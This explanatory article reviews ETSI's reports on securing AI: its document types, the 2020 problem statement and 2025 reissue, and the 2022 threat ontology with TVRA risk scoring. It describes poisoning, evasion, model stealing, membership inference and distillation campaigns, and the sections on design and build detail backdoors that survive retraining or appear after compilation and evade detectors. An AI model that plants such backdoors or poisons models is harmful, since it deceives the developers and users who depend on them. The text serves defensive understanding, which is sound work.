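# ETSI's work on securing artificial intelligence: the group reports and the move to a technical committee

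## ETSI, its kinds of document and the group founded in 2019

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) is a non-profit standards body based in Sophia Antipolis, in the south of France. It is best known for helping to create the GSM mobile phone standard and its successors up to 5G. In October 2019 ETSI announced a new group on the security of artificial intelligence (AI). The group wrote reports on threats to AI systems and possible defences until December 2023, when a permanent committee took over its work. That committee has reissued most of the reports and published formal standards, including the European Standard EN 304 223.

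ETSI's documents share a layout and numbering style but differ in authority, because ETSI has different rules about who may write and who must approve each kind. Some give the opinion of the organisations that took part. Others have been approved by a vote of national standards bodies and replace any conflicting national standard.

### Members and neighbours

ETSI's purpose, under the Directives that have applied since 1 September 2026, is to produce and maintain the technical standards its members require (ETSI, 2026). The members are organisations rather than countries: equipment makers, network operators, service providers, universities, research bodies, consultancies, user organisations and government departments. Full members have their seat in the area of the European Conference of Postal and Telecommunications Administrations, which extends well beyond the European Union. Organisations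 from elsewhere can join as associate members, and they too may vote in the technical groups. ETSI had more than 850 members from 65 countries when it announced the AI group (ETSI, 2019).

ETSI is one of three European standards organisations recognised under Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012, according to its teaching slides *The Standards Ecosystem* (2023). The other two are CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, which covers a wide range of products and services, and CENELEC, which covers electrical engineering. The members of CEN and CENELEC are national bodies, from 33 countries as of 2013, according to *About the European Standards Organizations*, a page from the American standards institute ANSI. A company that wants to shape a CEN standard therefore works through its own country's standards body, whereas at ETSI it joins directly, sends its own engineers and votes in its own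 name.

Direct membership helps industry start work quickly, but it also raises the question of who else takes part. In its 2025 report to the European Commission, ETSI counts four public-interest organisations among its full members: ANEC for consumers, ECOS for the environment, ETUC for trade unions and SBS for small businesses. Each pays a reduced contribution of 2,100 euros and may vote, propose work and stand for office. Their votes may count for less than a large manufacturer's, however, because ETSI weights votes on a scale tied to members' financial contributions, and a company's contribution depends on its turnover.

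National bodies also take part in ETSI, 38 of them according to the 2025 report. They have little to do with most of what ETSI publishes, and their role begins with the European Standard.

### The ladder of documents

ETSI publishes about 2,500 documents a year, in eight main types. The table describes the five that matter most for the AI work, based on ETSI's guide for drafters, *Writing World Class Standards*, and the definitions in its *Understanding standards*. The harmonised standard has its own row, although it is strictly a European Standard with a special legal status.

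| Document | Who writes it | Who approves it | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group Report (GR) | Industry Specification Group | The same group | Information only |
| Group Specification (GS) | Industry Specification Group | The same group | Can contain requirements |
| Technical Report (TR) | Technical committee | The same committee | Information only |
| Technical Specification (TS) | Technical committee | The same committee | Contains requirements |
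| European Standard (EN) | Technical committee | National standards organisations, by weighted vote | Contains requirements; becomes a national standard |
| Harmonised standard | Technical committee, at the European Commission's request | National standardisation bodies; the Commission then cites it in the EU's Official Journal | Following it gives a presumption that a product meets the law |

For the first four types, the people who write the text also approve it. The secretariat then tidies and publishes it, as ETSI's *Standards making process* explains, and no outside body votes. (The ETSI Standard and the ETSI Guide, two of the types missing from the table, go to a vote of the whole membership.) A Group Report and a Technical Report on the same subject can therefore have almost the same content and authority, but a different body is responsible for the text and maintains it.

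A European Standard takes longer. Once the technical committee has approved a draft, the secretariat sends it to the national standards organisations, each of which consults within its country and submits a national position. Countries' votes carry different weights, and a draft passes if at least 71% of the weighted votes cast, excluding abstentions, are in favour. If the consultation produces technical comments, the committee decides whether they require minor or substantial changes, and even minor changes lead to a new national vote.

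After publication, the national organisations must, by default, announce the standard within three months, publish or endorse it as a national standard within a further six, and withdraw conflicting national standards by the same date. While ETSI is drafting the standard, they must also refrain from national work that could prejudice the result, an obligation known as standstill. An ordinary Technical Specification creates none of these duties, even if its technical content is identical.

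European Standards are voluntary, since the EU regulation defines a standard as a specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". A company can ignore one unless a contract, a purchaser or a law requires it. Standards usually gain legal effect by becoming harmonised standards. EU product laws tend to set broad requirements; ETSI's drafting guide gives the example of a rule that equipment must not injure its user. The Commission can then send the standards bodies a standardisation request, which formally asks for standards that supply the detail. At ETSI, the national standardisation bodies decide whether to accept the request, adopt the proposed work items and approve the final text. The published standard becomes harmonised only after the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal. A manufacturer that follows it is then presumed to comply with the requirements the standard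 covers, while one that doesn't has to show compliance in another way.

An Industry Specification Group is easy to set up, but it may publish only Group Reports and Group Specifications, the two types at the top of the table, and it may not take on work mandated by the Commission. Under ETSI's current rules, four members or applicants for membership are enough to propose a group, and the Director-General can create it after consulting ETSI's Board. It runs for at most two years at a time and can be renewed. Organisations outside ETSI can take part without a vote if they sign an agreement. A technical committee can publish a fuller range of documents and answer a standardisation request, which was one reason the AI group changed status in 2023.

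### Informative and normative text

Standards writers call text normative if a user has to follow it to claim compliance, and informative if it only helps the user to understand. ETSI's drafting rules use a small set of verbs to distinguish the two. "Shall" expresses a requirement from which no deviation is allowed. "Should" expresses a recommendation, meaning that one course is preferable but others remain open. "May" gives permission, and "can" states that something is possible. The rules ban "must", except in direct quotation, to avoid doubt about whether it means the same as "shall".

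The AI group's first general report, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2020), is a Group Report. Near the front, a standard clause on verbs lists "should", "should not", "may", "need not", "will", "will not", "can" and "cannot", but not "shall". In an ETSI specification, the same clause opens with "shall" and "shall not", as in ETSI's *Modal verbs terminology*. ETSI omits "shall" from the reports' clause deliberately. In an online answer on requirements, it tells its drafters that Group Reports and Technical Reports are to be entirely informative and to avoid "shall", "must", "has to" and any other wording that would imply a requirement.

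Suppose a document said, "The developer should record where the training data came from." In a Group Report, this would be advice from the group's participants. In a Technical Specification, it would still be a recommendation, so a developer could decline it and still claim to comply with the specification. If the verb were "shall", which only normative documents may use, a developer who kept no such record could not claim compliance. A normative document may still use "shall" rarely, so a European Standard made up mostly of recommendations could require little. To know how much a standard requires, a reader has to check the verbs in its provisions (the individual requirements and recommendations).

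Drafters also have more work to do when they use "shall". Under their guide, every requirement should be unambiguous, complete and testable, with an obvious way to show that a product meets it. A report, by contrast, can describe a problem for which nobody yet has a test.

The cover of the problem statement also carries a disclaimer that the text "represents the views of those members who participated in this ISG" (Industry Specification Group), and not necessarily those of ETSI's whole membership. It would therefore be wrong to cite one of the group's reports as an ETSI requirement, or as a position that European countries had agreed on.

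### The Industry Specification Group on Securing Artificial Intelligence

ETSI announced the group at the start of October 2019. The group's five founding members were the network operators BT and Telefónica, the Chinese equipment maker Huawei Technologies, the consultancy Cadzow Communications, and the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). None of them was known mainly for developing AI models. The group first met in Sophia Antipolis on 23 October. At its second meeting, in January 2020, it appointed Alex Leadbeater of BT as chair, with Kate Reed of the NCSC and Tieyan Li of Huawei as vice-chairs.

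The launch announcement gave a reason for treating AI separately from other software. Autonomous machines may take decisions that harm the people who rely on them, either because of their design or because someone has interfered with them. ETSI argued that the usual cycle of network security (identify the risks, protect against them, detect incidents, respond) needed a fresh assessment once such a machine was involved. From this it derived three aims:

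- Protecting AI from attack, where AI is a component of a system and needs defending.
- Protecting against AI, where AI is itself the problem or makes conventional attacks more effective.
- Using AI for protection, where it strengthens conventional security measures.

ETSI's *Technical Committee (TC) Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI) Activity Report 2023* repeats the same three aims in almost the same words. The aims are quite different, so a group that takes on all three needs expertise in building models, in attackers' methods and in the day-to-day defence of networks.

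The group began with three pieces of work. The first was an ontology of AI threats, an organised account of the terms and how they relate, which would cover AI as a system, as an attacker and as a defence. ETSI said this was needed because there was "no common understanding" of what counted as an attack on AI. The second was a problem statement, which would define and rank the threats and so set the scope and timetable of later work. It was modelled on an earlier ETSI document on the security of network functions virtualisation, which means running telephone-network functions as software on general-purpose servers. The third was a report on the data supply chain, covering how developers obtain training data, what schemes exist for sharing it, and what standards might protect its integrity and confidentiality. According to ETSI (2020), the group had added two more by January 2020, a report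 on mitigating AI threats and work on the security testing of AI.

ETSI (2019) announced that the group would develop "technical specifications" to mitigate threats, and described both the ontology and the problem statement as specifications. Digital Watch's short notice of the launch, *ETSI establishes specification group on securing AI*, mentions a more ambitious final output of technical standards to identify, block and neutralise threats to and from AI. But ETSI published the problem statement in December 2020 as a Group Report with no requirements.

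That order of work was probably right. ETSI's drafting guide warns that a standard written too early may soon be out of date because the technology has moved on. The group's members had also not yet agreed on what an attack was, so they could hardly have written testable requirements against one. The early documents are therefore best judged as explanations of a problem, not as the specifications that the announcement had led readers to expect.

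### Models, training and inference

The problem statement defines AI broadly, as a system's ability to perform tasks that people would call intelligent if a human did them. It then focuses on machine learning, in which a program derives the rules for a task from data instead of developers writing them by hand.

That process produces a model, which can be thought of as a mathematical function, *y* = *f*(*x*; *θ*). The input *x* might be the text of an email, and the output *y* might be "spam" or "not spam". The parameters, *θ*, are the numbers inside the model that determine which output each input receives. A small model may have a few dozen parameters, and a large language model has many billions.

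Training means finding good values for *θ*. In the simplest case, the developer has a set of examples with known answers. A training program runs the model on the examples, compares its outputs with the answers, adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, and repeats until the accuracy is acceptable. The developer then tests the model on examples held back from training to see whether it works on new data.

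The problem statement distinguishes four kinds of learning by the data available. In supervised learning, every example has a label, the known answer. In semi-supervised learning, only some examples do. In unsupervised learning, none do, and the program looks for structure in the data, for instance by sorting it into clusters. In reinforcement learning, the program acts in an environment and learns from rewards which actions to take. Large language models don't fit this scheme neatly. Much of their training uses unlabelled text, but the model has to predict the next word, so the word that actually comes next serves as the label.

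Inference means using the finished model on new inputs. The parameters normally stay fixed, and only *x* changes. A fault introduced during training becomes part of the parameters and is present in every copy of the model, whereas a fault in one input at inference usually affects only the response to that input.

The problem statement describes securing AI as ensuring confidentiality, integrity and availability throughout a system's life. These concepts are older than machine learning, and the report uses their usual definitions. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can access the information. This includes the training data, which may contain personal or commercial secrets, and the parameters, which may have been expensive to produce. Integrity is the accuracy and completeness of the information and the methods that process it. It applies to the examples and their labels, the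 training program, the parameters and the outputs. An error in the examples or labels, the program or the parameters can lead to errors in the outputs. Availability means that authorised users can reach the system and use it on demand. A spam filter is unavailable if it is offline or, in practice, if it takes an hour to classify each message.

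## The problem statement of 2020

The problem statement, GR SAI 004, is 24 pages long. When ETSI (2021) publicised it in January, Alex Leadbeater, the group's chair, described its aim as "a comprehensive definition of the challenges faced when securing AI". Under the 2019 plan, it was to rank threats and recommend actions, as Converge Digest reported. The published text contains few recommendations, and the closest it comes to a ranking is a remark that training is the most critical stage of a system's life. The group left defences to its later report on mitigation.

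ETSI considered the Association for Computing Machinery's classification of AI, which has eleven categories, but found it too complicated and chose its own broad definition instead. In the full definition, an AI system performs its tasks by handling "representations, both explicit and implicit, and procedures". A written rule, such as "block any message from this address", is an explicit representation, while the parameters of a trained spam filter are an implicit one.

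### Eight stages and three properties

The group divides the life of a machine learning system into eight stages. For each stage, it names the security properties that are at risk in ways specific to machine learning.

| Stage | What happens | Properties at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | Developers collect data from sensors, logs, documents and other sources | Integrity |
| Data curation | They merge, clean, convert and label it | Integrity |
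| Model design | They choose the model's structure and the method of optimising it | Generic issues only |
| Software build | They specify, design and write the software | Generic issues only |
| Training | The training program adjusts the parameters | Confidentiality, integrity, availability |
| Testing | Developers try the model on data they held back | Availability |
| Deployment | The model handles real inputs | Confidentiality, integrity, availability |
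| Upgrades | Developers change the model, its parameters or the software around it | Integrity, availability |

Developers may cycle through the build, training and testing stages many times. A property that the table doesn't list for a stage may still be at risk there. For instance, someone could steal training data from a badly protected server during acquisition, but the table leaves this out because the same could happen to any other data.

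Confidentiality during training is the least obvious entry. In ETSI's example, an attacker who knows neither the original training data nor the parameters adds synthetic examples to the training set, with labels that encode information about the original data. Once the model has learned these examples, the attacker can submit the synthetic inputs and read the information from the outputs. An attacker who knows something about the parameters can instead hide the information in bits that the model doesn't use.

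The group uses "availability" unusually broadly. It links testing to availability because a crafted input can make a model fail to meet its specification, leaving the user without the function they needed. It counts poisoned training data as an availability problem for a similar reason. It does the same with "denial of features", an attack on programs that sort unlabelled data into clusters. The attacker reverses the weights given to the most informative features, so that they no longer guide the sorting. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of attacks, instead classes poisoning, backdoors and crafted inputs as attacks on integrity. It keeps availability for attacks that make a service unusable or unreliable, such as floods of requests. The survey's usage is easier to apply. A spam filter that lets one disguised message through is still running, and if every wrong output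 counts as a loss of availability, the term adds little to "integrity".

### What the attacker knows

ETSI grades attackers by their knowledge of the system:

- In a full knowledge attack, the attacker knows the inputs and outputs and also the internal design and operation.
- In a partial knowledge attack, the attacker knows the inputs and outputs but has only a limited understanding of the internals.
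- In a zero knowledge attack, the attacker knows the inputs and outputs and nothing about the internals.

Even a "zero knowledge" attacker therefore knows a good deal. A member of the public who types questions into a chatbot and reads the replies is in this position. Security researchers more often speak of white-box, grey-box and black-box attacks, and "zero knowledge" has an unrelated meaning in cryptography, so readers from either field may misunderstand the group's terms.

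### Poisoning and evasion

Poisoning is tampering that makes the deployed model behave as the attacker wants. The model may fail on certain inputs or learn something its designer never intended. ETSI describes three forms of poisoning.

Data set poisoning corrupts the training examples. Suppose an attacker gets spam labelled "not spam" into a filter's training set. The training program reduces the error on those examples as on all the others, so the parameters shift towards letting such messages through. The group says this is often the most direct form of poisoning and very hard to detect, because training sets are large and come from many sources. A large training set also dilutes the poison less than one might expect. Anand (2026) writes in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* that fewer than 300 poisoned files are needed to mislead a large language model.

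Algorithm poisoning interferes with the learning process itself. The group's example is federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without sharing their data. Each trains a model on its own data, and a coordinator combines the results. An attacker who controls one participant can manipulate that participant's contribution and so influence the combined model.

In model poisoning, the attacker replaces the whole deployed model with another. The group compares this to a traditional cyberattack in which someone alters or swaps files. This description is hard to reconcile with the document's statement elsewhere that poisoning requires action only in the training phase, since the attacker can swap the file long after training has ended.

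Evasion, which the group also calls an input attack, changes only the input *x* to a model *y* = *f*(*x*; *θ*), whereas poisoning usually changes the parameters *θ*. The attacker looks for a small change *δ* such that *f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*) differs from *f*(*x*; *θ*), although a person would notice little or no difference between *x* and *x* + *δ*. Changing a few pixels may be enough to make a classifier misidentify an image. The group also cites a 2018 experiment in which a small alteration to a traffic sign completely changed how a system interpreted it. Because the attack doesn't alter the model, checking that the model's files are intact will not detect it.

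### Backdoors and reverse engineering

In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a hidden pattern in the model during training, then submits an input containing a trigger during inference, which makes the model give an output that its owner didn't expect. The model can perform normally without the trigger, so ordinary tests won't reveal the problem. The trigger does nothing unless the pattern has been planted, so ETSI insists that a backdoor needs action in both phases, whereas poisoning and evasion each need action in only one.

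Attackers commonly plant backdoors by poisoning data, but a model can also inherit one through transfer learning, in which developers build a new "student" model from an existing "teacher". An update to the model's parameters can set off a backdoor planted earlier. The attacker may want a very specific output, or may only want to waste resources or degrade performance.

Reverse engineering aims to learn what the owner has kept secret. Users of most deployed systems see inputs and outputs but not parameters or training data. In model stealing, the attacker sends many inputs to the model, records the outputs and trains a new model on the pairs until it behaves much like the original. The copy can be useful even if its parameters differ from the original's. ETSI cites a 2016 paper in which researchers at Cornell Tech, EPFL and the University of North Carolina effectively reproduced the function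 of machine learning systems this way.

Two related attacks concern the data:

- **Membership inference:** given a data sample and access to the model, the attacker works out whether the sample was in the training set. If a hospital trained the model on patients with a particular disease, a positive answer reveals a diagnosis.
- **Model inversion:** given an output and access to the model, the attacker works back to the input that produced it.

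The document treats both as threats to confidentiality at deployment and says they are closely related to reverse engineering. In the same passage, it names the main confidentiality risk as a "back-door attack" that exposes the training set. This term doesn't match the document's own definition of a backdoor and probably refers to hiding training data in a model's labels or parameters.

### Backdoors from the design and the build

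The table's two entries of "generic issues only" have aged badly, because researchers have since planted backdoors through both model design and software build.

A model's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and connections (the form of *f*, not the numbers in *θ*). In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) hid a backdoor in the architecture of an image classifier. They added a connection from the input straight to a late layer, which they had altered to detect a small black-and-white checkerboard. The detector adds almost nothing when the checkerboard is absent, so the model works normally, but it adds such large values when the checkerboard is present that classification fails. In one test with ten classes of image, accuracy was 80.2% on clean images and 10.0%, no better than guessing, on images with the checkerboard.

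The researchers then kept the architecture, discarded all the parameters and retrained the model from scratch on different data, as a cautious user might. This removed two conventional backdoors, which had been stored in *θ*, but the architectural one still cut accuracy to chance. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes a later study in which an architectural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time after retraining on clean data, compared with less than 2% for a conventional one. Only 37% of professional reviewers noticed the addition to the model.

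Attackers can compromise the software build through the compiler, which translates a model into efficient code for a particular chip. *ImpNet* (2022) describes how a malicious compiler can insert a backdoor that cannot be found by inspecting the training data or the original model. This problem is arguably not specific to AI, since a malicious compiler can sabotage any software.

It is harder to say the same of the attack in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which used official, unmodified compilers. These compilers reorder a model's arithmetic to save time. Computers round their results, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ very slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). In ordinary models the differences were around a millionth or smaller and changed none of the decisions the researchers sampled. The researchers then built models that magnify the differences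 when a trigger is present. Before compilation the trigger had no effect, and four leading backdoor detectors found nothing. After compilation it worked every time in tests on six models and three compilers. The researchers also examined 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and in 31 of them found patterns that changed the model's decision after compilation, though nobody had planted them.

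The group could not have known of this work in December 2020. By January 2025, when ETSI reissued the problem statement, the papers on architectures and on malicious compilers had been public for more than two years, but the reissue repeats both of the 2020 findings word for word. There is less evidence of criminals using these methods. A commercial scanner has flagged models on Hugging Face that appear to contain architectural backdoors, but Childress and colleagues note that no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger them.

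### Bias, ethics and explainability

About a fifth of the problem statement covers subjects that it mostly places outside security. According to ETSI, bias "does not necessarily represent a security issue" and may only mean that a system fails to do its job. Ethical concerns do not directly affect confidentiality, integrity or availability, though they affect whether people trust a system. Explainability, meaning how well people can understand why a system reached a decision, is "more related to assurance and trust than to security".

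The document describes several sources of unwanted bias, such as choosing data to fit an assumption or surveying only people who are willing to answer. It distinguishes these from tendencies that designers want, such as a self-driving car erring on the side of caution. Its ethics examples include a pedestrian killed by a self-driving car in Arizona in 2018 and a Korean study in which a medical system agreed with the experts only half the time. The group doubts whether the many published ethics guidelines have changed anyone's decisions.

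The group was right not to cover every complaint about AI in a report on security, but its own example shows how hard it is to keep the subjects separate. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot on social networks, and within hours internet trolls had manipulated it into posting highly offensive messages. The document classifies this as bias, but most security engineers would call it an attack, because the trolls deliberately changed the behaviour of a deployed system. Explainability also affects security, because an owner who can't tell why a model gives its answers will struggle to find a backdoor in it. The introduction to this part of the document partly acknowledges the overlap, noting that malicious actors may exploit such features.

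### Real and theoretical attacks

The problem statement says that theoretical attacks on AI had become plentiful, while practical ones with enough motivation and impact were "less common". ETSI explains that many attacks existed only in academic papers because attackers had no motive or stood to gain too little.

The document's last part, on real-world cases, tends to support this. The advertising case concerns advertisers who disguise their material to get past ad blockers, some of which use machine learning to recognise advertisements by their appearance. It cites a 2019 research paper that set out nine classes of attack and demonstrated attacks that fooled eight ad classifiers. The malware case describes criminals who disguise malicious code to evade detection, but the study it cites tests a defence, a detector that withstood four methods of disguise on almost 70,000 software samples.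 Deepfakes, which replace one person's likeness with another's in an image or video, had already been used for hoaxes and financial fraud, but these are attacks made with AI and usually aimed at people. The remaining cases, on imitated handwriting, synthetic voices and a chatbot modelled on television characters, describe technologies that someone might misuse. None of the six cases describes a named attacker breaking a particular AI system in use.

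By 2026, there was much better evidence for one kind of attack, copying a model's abilities through distillation. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and developers routinely do it with their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy abilities from its model Claude. It says they held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. It also says that some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which made useful training material, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

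American security agencies made a wider accusation in September. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names those three companies as well as Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and says the campaigns had begun by late 2024. Both accounts come from the American side of a commercial and political rivalry. But if they are even roughly right, model stealing has taken place on a far larger scale than in the 2016 experiment. The agencies say the companies shortened their development times and spent less on training, which makes the motive plain.

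The evidence on poisoning is weaker. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers devoted to data poisoning, and says that such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report falsely that Donald Trump had died of rabies. People are clearly trying to poison AI systems, but a search summary may draw on pages that the system has just retrieved, so the false report doesn't show that anyone altered a model's training.

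For most other attacks, the group still seems to be right that practical cases are rarer than theoretical ones. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents, finds an extensive academic literature on attacks against AI but relatively few documented incidents. Attackers overwhelmingly prefer cheaper and more reliable methods such as phishing and stolen passwords. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) reports a classification of 133 incidents in production systems between 2019 and 2025, in which unreliable outputs and bias were the most common failures. Such counts probably miss many incidents, because a company may never discover that someone has copied its model, or may choose not to disclose it. The group's explanation for the rarity of practical attacks, that attackers had too little to gain, no longer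 holds for model stealing.

### The reissue of January 2025

ETSI republished the problem statement in January 2025 as a Technical Report, TR 104 221, which "updates and replaces" the original. The only visible difference between the two tables of contents is that "Explainability" has become "Explainability (explicability)".

The most important change is to the claim about real attacks. ETSI now says that practical attacks are increasingly being observed, especially those that use generative AI or impersonate people, and cites a forecast by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, that such attacks will grow. The old sentence about attacks of purely academic interest remains eleven pages later, with the same explanation about motive and reward. Because the new sentence emphasises impersonation, which is mostly a use of AI against people, it does little to update the account of attacks on AI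 systems themselves.

The reissue adds several references to the EU's AI Act of 2024. It quotes the Act's definition of an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, and calls ETSI's own definition consistent with it provided that the tasks can influence physical or virtual environments. That is a generous reading, since ETSI's definition rests on a comparison with human intelligence and the Act's does not. The reissue also notes that the Act requires testing of high-risk systems. Other additions discuss specialised AI chips and describe bias as a wider problem for society that technical standards should try to capture.

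Other edits look hasty. The list of lifecycle stages has a ninth entry, "Results", between deployment and updates, but the reissue never explains it and the table still has eight rows. The list of abbreviations expands CCS as "Cascading Style Sheet", although in the text it stands for a conference on computer security. A note on the common origin of the words "explainability" and "explicability" has "entomology" where it should have "etymology".

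The reissue adds nothing on language models beyond that passing reference to generative AI. It came out more than two years after the release of ChatGPT, yet its chatbot examples still date from 2016 and 2017, and it doesn't mention prompt injection, in which an attacker's text makes a language model follow the attacker's instructions. The broad definition of an input attack could cover prompt injection, but the examples there are altered pixels and traffic signs. The gap is wider for AI agents, which use language models to carry out tasks with other software. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reviews attacks on agents and sorts the attacks into eight classes, including those on an agent's tools, memory, plans and communication with other agents. Only backdoors have a close counterpart in ETSI's text.

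## The AI threat ontology

The problem statement describes attacks one at a time, whereas the ontology that ETSI promised at the group's launch was meant to set out how attackers, attacks and targets relate to one another. ETSI published it more than two years after the launch, in January 2022, as *AI Threat Ontology* (GR SAI 001), a 34-page Group Report. It covers AI as both a target and an attacker, so it is broader than the problem statement, which deals mostly with attacks on AI.

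### From a threat tree to typed relations

A taxonomy sorts things into kinds. ETSI's example is a threat tree from its older method for analysing risks to communications systems. "Threat" is at the top, with four kinds below it: interception, manipulation, repudiation (falsely denying that one did something) and denial of service. Manipulation includes forgery, corruption of information and loss of information. Each line in the tree means "is a", so forgery is a manipulation and a manipulation is a threat. ETSI fits attacks on AI into this tree without adding a branch. It classifies data poisoning, for example, as a form of information corruption.

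The tree can't show that one attack makes another possible. An intruder may have to intercept a password before masquerading as its owner, and masquerade as the owner before corrupting data. It also can't show relations that differ by direction, such as trust. In ETSI's example, a pupil should trust the teacher, but the teacher needn't trust the pupil.

In information science, an ontology adds relations of other types. It has classes (such as "threat"), attributes (ransomware has the attribute of encrypting files) and relationships between the classes. RDF, a web standard for describing data, writes each relationship as a subject, a predicate and an object, where the predicate names the type of relation. ETSI gives one example from security, together with its reverse:

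- ThreatAgent – enacts – Threat
- Threat – is enacted by – ThreatAgent

A threat agent is the person or thing that carries out a threat. In ETSI's fuller definition, the agent attacks a weakness in order to exploit a vulnerability. A weakness is a flaw in an asset, and it becomes a vulnerability only if some threat can exploit it. Suppose a company retrains its spam filter every night on messages that users have marked "not spam". The filter is the asset, and the unchecked feedback is the weakness. A spammer who opens accounts and marks their own messages as harmless is the threat agent, and the poisoning of the filter's training data is the threat. If the company let only its own staff mark messages, the filter would still learn from unchecked feedback, but this spammer could no longer exploit it.

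ETSI wrote out little more than this. Its older method already shows assets, weaknesses, threats and countermeasures in a diagram, and the group "strongly recommended" converting the whole method into an ontology but did not do so itself. It also blurred its own distinction by calling poisoning a form of information corruption, which is an "is a" relation, and then naming the relation "modifies". The group promised to define an AI threat and distinguish it from other threats, but it gave no such definition. The report is useful as a guide to vocabulary, but a security team could not load it into its software.

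### Four roles for AI and three aims for an attacker

AI can occupy several positions in this scheme. ETSI lists four:

- a threat agent, acting in place of a human one;
- an asset, as a designed part of the system;
- a countermeasure that protects other assets, such as a program that watches a network for unusual behaviour;
- a threat against a known weakness.

A spam filter is a countermeasure, because it protects mailboxes, but it is also an asset that needs protection. ETSI doesn't explain how an AI threat differs from an AI threat agent. It defines a threat to include the agent, the asset and the harmful action, so the list may count the same thing twice.

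An AI threat agent differs from ordinary attack software because it can observe the result of one attack and adjust the next. ETSI notes that intelligence does not help the attacker if an attack works in only one way and the defender can block it every time.

ETSI groups the problem statement's methods for attacking AI under three aims: to make a model do, learn or reveal the wrong thing.

- Do: the attacker wants a wrong output and uses evasion to get it. ETSI's example is a malware author who alters a program until a security product classifies it as harmless.
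- Learn: the attacker uses poisoning, either to make the model unreliable or to plant a backdoor.
- Reveal: the attacker uses model stealing, model inversion or membership inference.

The three categories, "learn", "do" and "reveal", are probably the most useful part of the report. They are easy to remember, and an analyst can often guess an attacker's aim before knowing the method. Typed relations could add a record of how the categories connect. A stolen copy of a model helps an attacker prepare an evasion attack, so "reveal" can enable "do". A backdoor needs "learn" first and "do" later. ETSI explains both connections in prose but not as typed relations.

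Some attackers target people's trust in a model more than the model itself. They might cause an AI security tool to raise so many false alarms that the analyst using it stops believing it. ETSI calls this "reputational compromise" and counts it as a loss of availability.

The group also lists who could attack, using a face recognition service as its example: the organisation that deploys the service, the vendor, the firm that labels the training images, the employees who log in with their faces, and outsiders who can influence what the system sees. One person can have several of these roles. For example, if the vendor retrains the model on login photographs, every employee also supplies training data.

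### The risk sum

The threat tree comes from ETSI's method for threat, vulnerability and risk analysis (TVRA), which the report also uses to calculate risk. The current edition is ETSI's *Method and pro forma for Threat, Vulnerability, Risk Analysis (TVRA)* (2025), TS 102 165-1. Risk is impact multiplied by likelihood, each scored from 1 to 3. An impact of 1 means little harm, 2 means harm too serious to neglect, and 3 means a threat to the basis of a business. A risk of 1 or 2 is minor, 3 or 4 is major, and 6 or 9 is critical.

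Likelihood takes more work to estimate. The analyst gives points for five things the attacker needs: time, expertise, knowledge of the system, opportunity and equipment. A higher total means a more difficult attack, and the ratings run from "basic" for 9 points or fewer to "beyond high" for more than 24. The analyst then uses this rating and the threat level, which combines the attacker's motivation and capability, to look up the likelihood in a table. The 2022 report mentions only the five factors and warns that AI can affect each of them for the worse.

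In an invented example, an attack on a company's customer records has an impact of 2. The attacker is interested but has modest resources, so the threat level is "moderate". The points and ratings are ETSI's.

| | Without AI | With AI, as standard equipment | With AI, as bespoke equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Two months: 7 | One week: 1 | One week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 | Proficient: 3 |
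| Knowledge of the system | Restricted: 3 | Restricted: 3 | Restricted: 3 |
| Opportunity | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Bespoke: 7 |
| Total and rating | 20, high | 11, enhanced-basic | 18, moderate |
| Likelihood | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Risk | 2 × 1 = 2, minor | 2 × 3 = 6, critical | 2 × 2 = 4, major |

The right-hand column reflects an instruction in ETSI's method to treat AI as bespoke equipment even if it runs on standard machines. ETSI's reason is that someone has to develop training data and apply it to the target. That made sense when attackers had to build their own models, but many can now use someone else's. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a US Government Accountability Office report to Congress, describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack in February 2026. In such a case, ETSI's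 instruction adds seven points of difficulty even though AI has made the attack easier.

Another instruction has the opposite effect. In a fully automated attack, the analyst can assume that motivation is "very high", because attacking is the software's sole purpose. In the example, that would raise the threat level to "severe" and the likelihood in the right-hand column back to 3. So two analysts could reach different results from the same facts, depending on which of these instructions they noticed.

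The scale is also coarse. "Likely" and "very likely" both count as 3, so if an attack on a badly protected server was already likely, AI could make such attacks ten times as frequent without changing the likelihood score.

ETSI recognises that the points can understate the risk when a whole technology changes, and it has a separate test for such changes. Let *X* be the time for which an asset must stay secure, *Y* the time needed to replace its protection, *T* the time needed to develop trust in the replacement, and *Z* the time until someone can break the present protection. If *X* + *Y* + *T* > *Z*, the risk is critical regardless of the points total. Suppose health records must stay secret for 20 years, new encryption would take five years to install and three more to become trusted, and an attack is 15 years away. The sum is 28 years, which exceeds 15, so the records are already at critical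 risk. ETSI's example is the quantum computer, but the test would also apply if AI shortened *Z*.

### Likelihood, impact and the attacks of 2026

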